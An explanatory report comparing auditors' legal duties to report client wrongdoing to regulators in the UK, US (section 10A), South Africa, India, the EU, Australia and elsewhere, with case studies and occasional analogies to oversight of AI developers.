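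4. The auditor cannot state in its report that the accounts give a true and fair view, or that the firm prepared them properly. This covers what people usually call a qualified audit report.
5. The auditor has to state in its report that the firm kept inadequate accounting records, that the accounts don't match the records, that it could not get all the information it needed, or that the directors wrongly used an exemption for small companies.

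The duty applies automatically when an auditor qualifies its report on a bank's accounts. For breaches, threshold conditions and doubts about the bank's survival, whether it applies depends on what the auditor reasonably believes.

The threshold for reporting a breach is low. The auditor doesn't need proof, only a reasonable belief that there *may* have been a breach and that it *may* matter to the regulator. A hunch is not enough, though, because the auditor must actually hold the belief and have reasonable grounds for it.

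The harder term is "material significance". The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which sets British auditing standards, defines it in *ISA (UK and Ireland) 250 Section B* (2009). A matter normally has material significance when its nature or potential financial impact makes it likely, on its own, to require investigation by the regulator. The auditor therefore has to predict what the regulator would want to investigate, which may depend little on the size of the error in the accounts. A director's small theft, for example, could matter more to the regulator than a large but innocent mistake in valuing a building.

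### From suspicion to report

Section B is the standard that explains how to carry out the duty. The FRC has revised it several times since 2009, most recently in *ISA (UK) 250 Section B* (2025). The FRC's *Re-Consultation on ISA (UK) 250 (Revised) and ISA (UK) 270 (Revised)* (2026) proposed replacing Section B with a new standard, ISA (UK) 270, for audits of periods that begin on or after 15 December 2027.

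The duty applies to what auditors come across in their normal work, and they do not have to search for reportable matters. However, the 2009 edition requires every member of the team to know enough about how the client is regulated to recognise something that might need reporting.

An auditor who finds an apparent breach gathers the available evidence and decides whether there is reasonable cause to believe that the breach is of material significance. Under the draft in the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 270* (2026), a minor, isolated breach that the firm has already corrected, and reported if appropriate, would not normally count. A minor breach may count if it suggests that the firm generally neglects the rules or that its managers are unfit to run it. Several small matters can also add up to a reportable one.

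The auditor may question staff and read correspondence, but needs less evidence than it would for an opinion on the accounts. If someone prevents the auditor from getting evidence it would expect to find, the auditor should normally report as soon as practicable, so a client can't delay a report by withholding documents.

Auditors usually discuss the matter with the client first and try to agree on the facts. But if the matter casts doubt on the directors' integrity or their competence to run the firm, the auditor must report it as soon as practicable, without telling them in advance. The FRC had this rule in 2009 and keeps it in the 2026 draft. The rule makes sense because a dishonest director who knew a report was coming could destroy records or move money.

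A matter that falls short of the duty may still be relevant to the regulator. The statute gives auditors only a right to report such a matter, but the 2009 edition of the auditing standard comes close to requiring it. If the auditor thinks the regulator should know about the matter, it must say so to the client's directors. If the directors can't show within a reasonable period that they have told the regulator, the auditor must report it directly.

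The FRC has been less willing to go beyond the existing law. It first proposed requiring auditors who found a reportable matter to consider whether to report it in the public interest, even where no law or ethical rule dealt with reporting it. It dropped that requirement in March 2026 as disproportionate to the risk. It estimated that the remaining changes to reporting would add about one hour to each audit. The estimate is that low only because most of the requirements already exist, so it is a poor guide to how much work a new duty would create for a profession that had never had one.

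### An example

Suppose a small savings bank tells the PRA each month how much cash and how many government bonds it could use to meet withdrawals. On Monday, a junior auditor checking the bonds for the annual accounts finds that the bank pledged £40 million of them to a lender in March but has counted them as available ever since. She has found a possible breach of the PRA's rules without looking for one, so she tells the partner in charge.

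On Tuesday, the team reads the pledge agreement and the last five monthly returns. The bank's treasurer says nobody updated the spreadsheet. Without the £40 million, the bank falls below the minimum the PRA has set for it. The partner concludes that the bank has probably broken reporting rules and may lack adequate resources, and that the PRA would want to investigate either problem. He doesn't yet know whether the treasurer's explanation is true or whether depositors are in danger, but the duty to report doesn't require him to know.

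On Wednesday morning, the partner tells the board and phones the PRA. The chairman says the bank would prefer to report the error itself. The bank may do so, but the partner must still make his own report. On Thursday, he confirms the call in writing. He names the bank and the legal power under which he is reporting, describes the problem and how he found it, and asks the PRA to acknowledge receipt.

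If the team had instead found an email on Tuesday in which the finance director told the treasurer to leave the pledged bonds in the returns, the partner would have had reason to doubt the integrity of someone running the bank, and he would have called the PRA that afternoon without warning the board. If the bank had miscounted the bonds in a single return, then corrected the figure and told the PRA before the audit began, the partner would probably have had nothing to report.

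### Before the 2008 crisis

The duty was in force the whole time British banks were taking the risks that nearly destroyed several of them. By then, the Financial Services Authority (FSA) had taken over banking supervision from the Bank of England, and the regular meetings that followed the 1987 Act had largely stopped. The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee looked at Northern Rock, HBOS and the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), three banks that taxpayers had to rescue.

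In 2006, the FSA did not meet the auditors of Northern Rock or HBOS, and it met the auditor of RBS once. In 2007, when the crisis began, it met each bank's auditor once. In 2008, it held two meetings with the auditors of Northern Rock and HBOS, and none with the auditor of RBS. The committee called this "a dereliction of duty by both auditors and regulators".

The FSA received at least one warning. On 11 September 2007 PwC, the successor to Price Waterhouse, told the regulator that it had concerns about Northern Rock's survival. Northern Rock asked the Bank of England for emergency support two days later, so the report came too late to prevent the crisis. PwC maintained that it had seen no material uncertainty about the bank's future when it finished its previous audit, in January 2007. The committee found this complacent. It thought the auditors should have recognised the danger, because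 Northern Rock had been growing extremely fast on money borrowed in wholesale markets.

The committee concluded that the auditors either were culpably unaware of the mounting dangers or culpably failed to alert the supervisor. A duty to report can address only the second fault, since an auditor who sees no problem has nothing to report. The auditors' evidence mostly points to the first. KPMG and Deloitte both told the committee that, at the end of 2007, they had not seen sufficient reason to doubt that most of their banking clients would survive.

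The number of meetings is also an imperfect measure, because an auditor can report in writing without meeting the supervisor. But an auditor who seldom talks to the supervisor will find it harder to predict what the supervisor would consider significant, and the duty depends on that prediction. A confidential report also lets an auditor raise doubts about a bank's survival with the supervisor without starting a run. Auditors are reluctant to express such doubts publicly because depositors may withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail.

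The committee wanted legislation to require dialogue, perhaps through quarterly meetings for every bank whose failure could threaten the financial system. According to Wired-Gov's *Auditors report* (2011), its chairman said in June 2011 that the Government's response was not good enough. Contact did recover, and the ICAEW's later review, *Audit of banks*, listed better and more regular dialogue with supervisors among the most important improvements since the crisis.

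### PwC and London Capital & Finance

On 16 August 2024, the FCA fined PwC £15 million for failing to report a suspicion of fraud. It was the FCA's first fine against an audit firm, according to Linklaters' *FCA fines auditor for failing to flag fraud suspicions*, and it came nearly 23 years after the duty in the 2000 Act took effect.

The client was London Capital & Finance (LCF), which sold "minibonds", debt that investors cannot trade, to members of the public and was supposed to lend the proceeds to companies. PwC expected a simple audit of about two weeks. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes what happened instead, in September and October 2016:

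- **8 September:** The team's notes asked whether there was "something wrong" at LCF. Basic documents were missing, including bank statements and signed loan agreements. The team discovered that payments from two supposedly separate borrowers had come from the same bank account.
- **13 September:** The auditors took legal advice on an email to LCF, because they feared that it might alert the client to their suspicions.
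- **14 September:** At a meeting, LCF denied knowing about certain directorships until the auditors produced evidence of them.
- **20 September:** The team sent a suspicious activity report to PwC's own money-laundering unit.
- **10 October:** PwC signed a clean audit opinion.

A senior person with complete control of LCF's daily operations had also behaved aggressively towards the auditors. The auditors had wondered whether some of the borrowers existed.

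The FCA found that PwC suspected fraud by 8 September and should have reported promptly once it had formed a reasonable belief, without waiting to see whether the suspicion went away. The FCA did not name an exact date by which the report was due. By 20 September, the team had put its concerns in writing for colleagues, but it never told the FCA during the audit.

PwC's staff knew that information about a client's possible involvement in fraud would be of material significance to the FCA. The firm had lawyers, risk managers and a specialist unit working on the case, but it didn't make the report. The FCA judged the breach negligent rather than deliberate or reckless.

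The clean opinion did not release PwC from its duty to report its earlier belief, so the FCA made no finding on whether the auditors had stopped suspecting fraud by October. If an auditor could cancel the duty by becoming satisfied later, it would always have a reason to wait, and the client would have a strong reason to provide reassurance. The FCA's approach may still seem harsh on an auditor who has investigated a suspicion and honestly dismissed it, and regulators will receive some reports about suspicions that turn out to be unfounded. The approach also depends heavily on the line between ordinary professional scepticism, which the FCA accepts does not trigger the duty, and a reasonable belief that fraud may have occurred, which does.

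An early report could have reduced investors' losses, because LCF raised nearly three-quarters of the money after April 2017, more than six months after PwC's audit. It had issued minibonds worth £9.95 million by the end of April 2016 and issued another £53.4 million over the following year. When it collapsed in January 2019, the total was £237.2 million, sold to 11,625 people. It is less certain that the FCA would have acted on a report. The FCA did not order LCF to withdraw its misleading promotions until December 2018, and it does not hold PwC directly responsible for the investors' losses.

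The fine was probably many times what PwC earned from an audit it had expected to finish in two weeks. The FCA can also publicly censure an auditor or disqualify it from auditing regulated firms. But it fined PwC only after the client had collapsed and several authorities had started investigating.

### How many reports do auditors make?

The FCA's *Guidance for auditors* gives an email address for reports and says that a team acknowledges each one and sends it to the relevant supervisors. Neither the guidance nor the PwC notice nor the Lords committee's report gives the number of reports received. The cases that become public are mostly failures, because outsiders would probably never hear of a confidential report that led a regulator to correct a problem early.

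## How does section 10A work in the United States, and why is it seldom used?

Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 is the American version of the duty, and it covers the auditors of public companies. According to public counts, it has led to about five reports a year to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets. The number is low at least partly because an auditor has to go through several steps inside the company before it must report anything to the SEC. It is harder to tell whether the low number means the duty works well or badly.

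### Where the duty came from

Congress created section 10A, including the reporting duty, in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of December 1995. People often mistakenly credit the duty to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The mistake is understandable because the 2002 Act supplied most of the section's present text.

The amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Audit requirements* (2019) show that Sarbanes-Oxley, among other changes, restricted the consulting work that an audit firm may do for a company it audits, required lead audit partners to rotate, and put an audit committee of independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor. In the reporting steps, it mostly replaced "independent public accountant" with "registered public accounting firm". The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees these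 firms, confirms in *Auditor Responsibilities for Detecting, Evaluating, and Making Communications About Illegal Acts* (2024) that auditors' substantive obligations have not changed since 1995.

The section 10A duty took effect for financial years beginning in 1996 or 1997, depending on the company. It was already in force when Enron and WorldCom misled their investors, and it did not prevent those frauds.

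### From a suspicious payment to the SEC

Suppose an audit firm is checking the 2025 accounts of a listed company that makes water pumps. The company, the bribe and the dates in this example are invented, but the order of events and the deadlines come from the U.S. Code.

- **Monday 2 February 2026:** An auditor finds that the company paid $2 million to a consultant who left no record of any work. An email suggests that the consultant passed the money to a foreign official who awards water contracts. The audit firm now has information that an illegal act may have occurred, so it must determine whether one is likely. If so, it must consider the possible effect on the accounts, including fines, penalties and damages.
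- **Monday 9 February:** The firm concludes that bribery is likely. It tells the finance director and makes sure that the audit committee knows too, which the law requires "as soon as practicable".
- **Monday 23 February:** The chief executive insists that the consultant did real work, and the board does not overrule him. The firm now reaches the three conclusions that the law requires before it can go further. The bribe has a material effect on the accounts, because the likely fines are large. Neither management nor the board has taken timely and appropriate action. And the firm reasonably expects that this failure will force it to depart from its standard audit opinion or resign.
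- **Tuesday 24 February:** The firm reports these conclusions to the board of directors.
- **Wednesday 25 February:** The company has until the end of this day, one business day after the board received the report, to notify the SEC and give the audit firm a copy of the notice.
- **Thursday 26 February:** If no copy arrived on Wednesday, the firm must either resign or send the SEC its own report by the end of Thursday.

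An audit firm that resigns because the company failed to notify the SEC must still send the SEC its report by the same deadline, so resigning does not keep the finding from the SEC.

The report goes to the SEC's Office of the Chief Accountant. Under the SEC's (1997) rule implementing section 10A, it stays confidential for as long as the SEC's own investigation files would. Private parties cannot sue the audit firm over any conclusion or statement in the report. If the firm wilfully withholds the report, the SEC can impose a civil penalty on it and on anyone who caused the failure.

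That immunity covers only reports that an auditor sends at the end of the sequence. If the firm had phoned the SEC on 2 February, this clause would not have protected it from a lawsuit by the company. Section 10A therefore creates a duty to report without the wider right to report that British bank auditors have.

### Where the chain can stop

In the invented case, the SEC hears nothing for more than three weeks, even though everyone except the chief executive and the board does what the law intends. In many cases it would lawfully hear nothing at all, because the chain can end at any of these points:

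1. The auditor never finds the illegal act. The law requires audit procedures that give reasonable assurance of detecting illegal acts with a direct and material effect on the figures in the accounts. It does not require a search for every breach of safety or environmental law, which may affect the accounts only later, through fines.
2. The auditor finds something odd but decides that an illegal act is unlikely. The consultant might produce a plausible set of reports on water policy.
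3. The act is clearly inconsequential, in which case the auditor does not even have to make sure that the audit committee knows about it.
4. The act has no material effect on the accounts. A serious danger to the public can fail this test if it would cost the company little, as a disabled safety filter at an AI company might.
5. The company takes timely and appropriate action. If the pump company stopped the payments, dismissed those responsible and accounted properly for the likely fines, the auditor would not have to tell the SEC about the bribe.
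6. The company does too little, but the auditor thinks it can still give its standard opinion and keep the client.

The audit firm, which the client pays, decides for itself whether an illegal act likely occurred, whether it was material and whether it was properly corrected. If the firm gets this wrong, the SEC would normally have no reason to know the question had come up.

An early resignation could also keep a finding from reaching the SEC. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, notes in *Securities Exchange Act* (2003) that section 10A still applies to an auditor who resigns. But the statute's explicit rule on resignation covers a firm that leaves after reporting to the board. A firm that quit on 9 February could argue that it had nothing to report because it left before reaching the three conclusions. The SEC tries to catch such cases by reading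 the notices it receives when auditors leave.

Finally, the company and the auditor can both break the law by staying silent. The strict one-day deadlines start only when the auditor reports to the board, so they don't apply if the auditor never does.

### What the SEC received, and what it did

According to GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2000), the SEC had received six section 10A reports by 14 December 1999. A later GAO count put the total at 29 by 15 May 2003. The SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* (2025) gives an average of approximately five a year over 29 years, which implies about 145 reports in all.

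The SEC made this estimate because federal agencies need approval for paperwork they impose on ten or more people a year. It receives fewer than ten reports a year under the section 10A rule, so it let its approval for the rule lapse in 2021. It later applied to renew the approval only in case the number rises.

These figures appear to include both notices that companies sent to the regulator, as the law requires, and reports that auditors sent because their clients had not. Neither agency separates the two, so we don't know how often an American auditor has reported a client to the regulator. The number could be well below five a year.

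The SEC evidently learns about most accounting violations from sources other than section 10A reports. GAO reported that the SEC's enforcement division handled about 600 cases in its latest financial year, of which about 23 percent, or nearly 140, involved accounting or auditing. Section 10A was producing about seven reports a year at the time. Even if every report had led to a separate case, the reports would have accounted for only about one in twenty of these cases. The others came from sources such as news articles, letters, and referrals from the Justice Department and stock exchanges.

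The few reports the SEC received were often useful. SEC officials told GAO that they investigate every one. Of the 29 companies named in reports by May 2003, the SEC had taken action against 8, was still investigating 10, and had closed the other 11 cases without formal action. In the cases where it acted, the SEC alleged, among other things, that companies had put fraudulently valued assets in their accounts or recorded revenue improperly.

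A closed case did not necessarily mean that the auditor had been wrong. Some of the companies had gone out of business or no longer had publicly traded shares, and others corrected the problem after talking to the SEC. This record might encourage a regulator worried about being flooded with trivial reports, but the reports were probably so productive because auditors had to be very sure before sending one. A lower threshold would presumably bring in weaker cases along with more good ones.

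### The cases against silent auditors

The SEC first took action against auditors for breaking section 10A on 31 October 2000, almost five years after Congress passed it. One of the first cases concerned Solucorp, a company whose managers had backdated a licensing agreement to count the fees in an earlier quarter. According to FindLaw's *Greater Use of SEC Enforcement Tool Against Accounting Firms Has Important Consequences*, the accountant knew about the backdating and told the chief financial officer of Solucorp's main operating subsidiary, but then signed a clean audit opinion without taking any further action.

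In 2002, a federal court in New York ruled that an accountant's obligations under section 10A begin when he learns of information indicating that an illegal act may have occurred. The SEC did not have to show that he knew for certain that the act was illegal, or that he had acted fraudulently or recklessly. The court reasoned that a stricter test would make no sense, because the statute then requires the accountant to find out whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred.

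FindLaw describes the threshold for investigating as low, whereas the SEC wrote in 2025 of section 10A's "high reporting threshold". Both are right, because an auditor must investigate when it has very little information, but needs much more before it must report to the SEC. The Solucorp accountant failed near the start of the process, when he should have made sure that the directors knew.

By May 2003, the SEC had brought seven actions against auditors for failing to report. Six had ended in settlements. In five of these, the auditors agreed to be suspended from practising before the SEC for between one and ten years, and in the sixth they paid a financial penalty. The seventh was still in court. The penalties were serious for those the SEC caught, since a ten-year suspension may hurt an accountant who audits public companies far more than losing one client. These figures cover only the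 duty's first seven years or so, and the SEC may have enforced it more or less vigorously since.

### Why are there so few reports?

In both GAO reviews, the accountants' professional body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), said that when auditors raise a likely illegal act, management or the board usually deals with it promptly, so no report is due. SEC officials agreed that this was one reason reports are rare. The SEC also noted in its 2025 filing that the duty gives auditors extra leverage over management. The pump company's auditor, for example, can warn the chief executive on 9 February that the SEC will hear about the bribe within weeks if he does nothing. If such warnings always led management to act, the duty would be working even though auditors filed no reports.

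The AICPA had not studied the question, however, and it represents the accountants who were filing so few reports. SEC officials told GAO in 2000 that reports were also rare because auditors sometimes decide that none is required, an explanation the AICPA rejected. The SEC had identified seven further cases in which an auditor might have owed it a report. It concluded that four showed no sign of an illegal act requiring one, and the other three were under active enforcement. The SEC had received only six reports at the time, and auditors may have owed it three more in the cases under enforcement.

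The later actions against auditors make it clearer that some reports were missing, since most of the auditors accepted suspensions. But the SEC could count only the cases it found. If an auditor wrongly decides that a bribe is immaterial, the SEC won't find out unless something else exposes the bribe, so the true number of missing reports could be much larger.

A third explanation, for which there is direct evidence, is that the trigger is narrow. The SEC estimates that it will keep receiving about five reports a year, citing the high threshold, and says that companies have rarely met all the conditions. This partly overlaps with the AICPA's explanation, since correcting the problem avoids a report only because Congress made failure to correct it one of the conditions.

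The narrow trigger can't fully explain why reports are so rare, though, because the number of reports changed while the trigger stayed the same. The SEC received fewer than two reports a year up to December 1999, and then almost seven a year until May 2003. Auditors may have become more willing to report once the SEC started taking action against those who didn't. But the second period also included the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, so there may have been more to report, and the first included months before any auditor had finished an audit under the new law. With so few reports, the rise is only weak evidence that auditors' willingness to report matters.

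The last explanation is that auditors don't notice most illegal acts. Ho (2024) reports in *PCAOB Sets Aside Noncompliance With Laws and Regulations for Now* that the Consumer Federation of America, which wants auditors to do more, cited a study that found only a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. The study estimated that fraud destroyed 1.6 percent of companies' share value each year, or $830 billion in 2021. But the one-third figure covers frauds detected by anyone, so we can't use it to work out how many frauds auditors should have caught.

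The evidence is good enough to reject the strongest version of the AICPA's explanation, that auditors stay silent only because companies correct the problems. It also shows that the trigger keeps the number of reports down. It doesn't show how many of the remaining cases involved problems that companies corrected, how many involved problems that auditors wrongly dismissed, and how many involved problems that nobody saw.

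It would help to know how many likely illegal acts auditors report to audit committees each year. If they report thousands and companies correct nearly all of them, five reports to the SEC is a good result. If they report only a few dozen, the main problem is probably detection. The PCAOB already inspects audits, so its inspectors could sample the files, count these warnings and check what each company did next. They could also review the files of companies that the SEC later charged with fraud, to see whether the auditor missed the signs or saw them and decided they didn't matter.

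### The attempt to widen auditors' work

The PCAOB's most ambitious attempt to change this system dealt with how auditors detect illegal acts. On 6 June 2023, it proposed to replace its standard on illegal acts by clients, which it had taken over from the AICPA as an interim measure in 2003. The law firm Sidley (2023) explains that the existing standard gives auditors limited responsibility for violations arising from a company's operations. The standard presumes that auditors lack a sufficient basis for recognising many of these violations.

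The proposal would have required auditors to identify every law and regulation whose breach could materially affect a company's accounts, directly or indirectly. For the pump company, that might include laws on bribery, product safety and pollution as well as tax and pensions. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the auditor would also have had to tell management and the audit committee as soon as it learned that a breach had occurred or might have. The PCAOB expected companies to correct problems sooner as a result, sparing investors some of the cost of legal penalties.

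The proposal could have led to more reports by increasing detection, but it would not have changed the three conditions for telling the SEC. Congress wrote those into the statute, and the PCAOB can't relax them. A company could still have kept the newly discovered problems from the SEC by correcting them.

Even so, audit firms, public companies and stock exchanges strongly opposed the proposal. According to Accounting Today's *PCAOB calls off NOCLAR for this year*, the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit profession, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce organised a campaign of comment letters. (NOCLAR is short for "noncompliance with laws and regulations".) Opponents said that the existing rules worked and that the proposed ones would turn auditors into legal compliance officers.

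Mondaq's *US Audit Board Rightly Paused New Plan for Illegal Act Reporting* puts most sharply the objection that auditors lack the expertise to judge whether an act is illegal. The PCAOB's own standard describes that judgment as "normally beyond the auditor's professional competence". This is a good argument against making auditors search through every law that applies to a large company, but a weaker one against making them assess the violations they happen to find, because section 10A has required them since the 1990s to judge whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred.

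The same article criticizes the proposal for departing from section 10A, which only requires auditors to look for illegal acts with a direct and material effect on the accounts. But the PCAOB regarded section 10A as a baseline, and a minimum set by Congress doesn't by itself prevent a regulator from requiring more. The better question was whether detecting more illegal acts would be worth the cost.

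The PCAOB held a public discussion of the proposal in March 2024 and reopened it for comment. In November, shortly after Donald Trump won the presidential election, it said that it would take no further action that year. Its staff had just published guidance on auditors' existing duties instead. The SEC must approve the PCAOB's standards, and some observers had doubted that it could approve this one before the administration changed. Ho reports that Lynn Turner, a former chief accountant of the SEC, called the decision "a total capitulation to the large auditing firms".

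The project has since returned in a more modest form. Steven Laughton, who joined the PCAOB's board under its new leadership, said that the earlier attempt had "struck out" and that a more moderate one might have succeeded (WilmerHale, *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting*, 2026). In May 2026, the new leaders dropped almost all of their predecessors' unfinished projects (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects*, 2026). In June, they asked the public whether to take up noncompliance again (Ho, *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time*, 2026).

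This time the Center for Audit Quality (2026) supported a project on the subject, without committing itself to anything like the 2023 version. The PCAOB's current agenda, in *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, includes a project that would base auditors' work on the level of risk and consider bringing the standard into line with section 10A. PCAOB staff are still reviewing comments and writing a project plan, and the board has set no date for a new proposal.

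## Which other auditors have such a duty?

Company auditors in South Africa, India, Australia and the European Union must also report certain findings to a public authority, and so must almost everyone who helps run or advises a British pension scheme. These laws differ most on whether the client must be told first and how serious a problem must be to require a report. South Africa's criteria are among the broadest, and its auditors recently made more reports in three months than the US Securities and Exchange Commission receives in twenty years under section 10A.

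### Who hears first

Suppose an auditor discovers on Monday 1 June 2026 that a listed company's finance director has been moving company money into his own account and has taken the equivalent of 20 million rupees, a little over $200,000.

South Africa's *Auditing Profession Act* (2005, as amended up to 2021) requires an auditor to report an irregularity without delay to the Independent Regulatory Board for Auditors (IRBA). The auditor must send the board of directors a copy within three days. Within 30 days of the first report, the auditor must also try to discuss it with the directors, give them a chance to respond, and send IRBA a second report. The second report must state that there was no irregularity, that the irregularity has stopped and the company has taken adequate steps to prevent or recover any loss, or that the irregularity is continuing.

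IRBA regulates auditors, not the companies they audit. It must pass continuing cases to the regulator responsible for the matter, but the Act doesn't require it to pass on other cases. If the finance director repaid the money by the end of June and the board tightened its controls, the company's own regulator might never hear about the theft.

In India, the auditor must tell the company before the government. Under section 143 of the Companies Act 2013 and the rules made under it, the auditor has two days to notify the board or its audit committee, which then has 45 days to reply. The auditor has another 15 days to send the central government its report, the reply and its comments. The government might therefore first learn of the theft on 2 August, two months after the auditor did.

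The EU rule is more favourable to the client. Article 7 of Regulation 537/2014 covers auditors of "public-interest entities", which are mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. An auditor who suspects an irregularity must tell the company and invite it to investigate and fix the problem. The auditor has to inform an authority only if the company "does not investigate the matter". That wording could let a company prevent a report by opening a weak investigation, although a national authority might well argue that a sham one doesn't count.

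In Australia, section 311 of the Corporations Act 2001 gives an auditor 28 days after discovering a problem to notify the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC). The auditor may talk to the directors in the meantime, but the deadline doesn't depend on what they say.

Telling the client first works reasonably well for theft from the company, because most boards want to stop a director from stealing from them. It works less well when the company benefits from the problem. A developer that leaves a safety filter off for business customers harms other people, and may save money every week that it delays the repair. India's timetable would give such a developer up to two months before the government found out. It also has no exception like the one for British bank auditors, who must report without warning the directors if they doubt the directors' integrity.

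South Africa's sequence avoids this problem and still gives the client a hearing, but the regulator will receive some reports about matters the client could have quickly cleared up.

### How serious the problem must be

India has the clearest threshold. An auditor must report fraud by officers or employees to the government if it involves at least 10 million rupees, or roughly $100,000. Smaller frauds go to the board or audit committee, and the company discloses them in its annual report. Auditors can apply this test without guessing which findings would interest an official. But it works because fraud usually involves a measurable sum of money, while it's often impossible to put a monetary value on a fault in a safety filter until someone has been hurt.

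In Australia, an auditor with reasonable grounds to suspect a significant breach of the Corporations Act must report it, even if the company has already dealt with it. Auditors must report a less significant breach only if they believe that commenting in the audit report or telling the directors won't deal with it adequately. Under section 10A, the American duty, a company can avoid a report by correcting even a grave offence. Australia allows this only for lesser ones, which seems better, since officials may want to know about a grave offence even after it has ended.

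Australian auditors must also report any attempt to coerce, manipulate or mislead the people doing the audit, or to otherwise interfere with it. This is useful because auditors often know that someone has lied to them before they know what the lie hides. Under a rule like Australia's, London Capital & Finance's denials to PwC about certain directorships might have been enough to require a report, even before PwC had worked out whether there was a fraud.

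Article 12 of the EU regulation is much closer than Article 7 to the British duty on bank auditors. It requires the auditor to promptly report information that may lead to a material breach of the rules governing the client's particular business, material doubt about the client's survival, or a refused, qualified or adverse audit opinion. Ireland's rules on investment firms, which Better Regulation reproduces, require reports in similar circumstances and also cover what the auditor learns while auditing a closely linked company.

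Article 12 doesn't depend on whether the client investigates, but it is most useful for banks and insurers, which have licences that can be revoked and a supervisor to receive the report. A listed furniture maker has few rules specific to its trade, so only Article 7 would apply to many of its possible offences. A frontier developer would be in much the same position unless a legislature gave it specific rules and a regulator.

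### A duty on more than the auditor

Section 70 of the UK's Pensions Act 2004 requires a pension scheme's auditor to report to the Pensions Regulator if they have reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken a legal duty relevant to running the scheme and that the breach is likely to be of material significance to the regulator. The same requirement applies to trustees, managers, employers, administrators and other professional advisers, including the scheme's actuary. Reporting doesn't breach any other duty the person owes, but lawyers need not hand over privileged material.

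The regulator has published a traffic-light system to make "material significance" easier to apply. People must report "red" breaches, need not report "green" ones, and must use their judgement about "amber" ones. They consider the cause of the breach, its effects, how the scheme reacted and whether the breach points to wider problems. A breach caused by dishonesty is likely to be red even if the sum is small.

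Because the duty covers many people, it is harder for a pension scheme to hide a problem by controlling what its auditor sees. If an employer stops paying contributions, the administrator may notice months before the auditor arrives. A similar law for AI could bind a firm that tests one model for a week and a consultant who reviews its security, as well as the annual auditor. But each person may assume that someone else has reported, or they may all report the same problem and give the regulator duplicates to read.

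### When no law requires a report

In many countries, statutes do not require auditors to report every serious offence they find. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, whose code of ethics many national accounting bodies adopt, addressed this situation in 2016 with a standard called *Responding to Non-Compliance with Laws and Regulations*. It took effect in July 2017.

An auditor who suspects a breach must look into it, raise it with management and usually the board, advise them to correct it, and comply with any legal duty to report. The auditor must then decide whether the public interest calls for further action, which may include telling an authority even though no law requires it. The code does not treat such a disclosure as a breach of confidentiality. If the auditor has reason to believe a breach is imminent and would cause substantial harm to investors, employees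 or the public, the auditor may report it immediately.

This gives auditors a right to report and obliges them to consider using it. The board's first draft, in 2012, would have required auditors to report some suspected illegal acts, but the board withdrew the requirement after many accountants objected. The American profession's version, which took effect in 2023, leaves out even the permission to disclose without the client's consent.

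The right also has a legal weakness, because a professional body can promise not to discipline an accountant for disclosing a secret but can't stop the client from suing for breach of contract. Under the standard, accountants should consider whether the law would protect them, and they may not make a disclosure that the law forbids. An accounting firm that had signed confidentiality terms like OpenAI's would still risk being sued, because those terms make no exception for disclosures that only a code of ethics permits.

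An accounting firm that audited an AI developer's safety controls would have to follow the standard, which covers public health and safety laws as well as financial ones. The standard doesn't apply to most people who evaluate frontier models today, because they are not accountants.

### Medical devices

Before a company can sell a heart valve or breast implant in the EU, a notified body must certify it, as with certain high-risk AI systems. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. Under Regulation 2017/745, a notified body must enter certain information in a European database that the authorities can read:

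- Every certificate that it issues, refuses, restricts, suspends or withdraws.
- For implants and devices in the highest risk class, its evaluation of the manufacturer's regular safety updates, with details of any action it has taken.

The first item resembles the duty on notified bodies under the EU AI Act and has the same gap, because a manufacturer that corrects a fault in time can keep its certificate. The second item partly closes the gap for the most dangerous devices, since the authorities can read the assessor's opinion of a product while its certificate is still valid. For implants and devices in the highest class, the updates come at least once a year in most cases, which is too slow for an emergency.

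The EU wrote its 2017 medical device regulation partly in response to a breast implant scandal. Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company, filled implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid the evidence when its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, made announced visits. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. A stronger reporting duty would have achieved little here, because TÜV Rheinland had apparently not discovered it. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that, under the old rules, a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, but had to act if it had evidence that a device might not comply. The new regulation requires surprise visits at least once every five years.

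### The duties compared

| Regime | Trigger | Degree of belief | Client told first? | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Unlawful act by managers that causes material loss, is fraud or theft, or materially breaches a fiduciary duty | Reason to believe | No, within 3 days afterwards | Without delay; second report within 30 days | Audit regulator | Fine, up to 10 years in prison, or both; civil liability |
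| India | Fraud by officers or employees of at least 10 million rupees | Reason to believe | Yes, within 2 days; it has 45 days to reply | 15 days after the reply | Central government | 500,000 rupees if the client is listed, otherwise 100,000 |
| EU, Article 7 | Irregularity that the client does not investigate | Suspicion, or reasonable grounds for it | Yes | None stated | Authority that the member state chooses | Member states decide |
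| EU, Article 12 | Material breach of rules for the client's business, doubt about its survival, or an opinion that is not clean | Information that may bring one of these about | Not required | Promptly | Usually the client's supervisor | Member states decide |
| Australia | Significant breach of the Corporations Act, a lesser one not adequately dealt with, or interference with the audit | Reasonable grounds to suspect a breach | Not required | As soon as practicable, within 28 days | ASIC | Criminal penalties |
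| UK pensions | Breach of a duty relevant to running the scheme, likely to be of material significance | Reasonable cause to believe | Not required | As soon as reasonably practicable | Pensions Regulator | Up to £5,000 for an individual, £50,000 for others |
| International ethics standard | Breach of law where the public interest calls for disclosure | Auditor's judgement | Usually | None | An appropriate authority | None for deciding not to disclose |
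| EU medical devices | Certificate decisions; evaluations of safety updates for the riskiest devices | Notified body's own conclusion | Not required | None stated | Authorities, through a database | Possible loss of designation |

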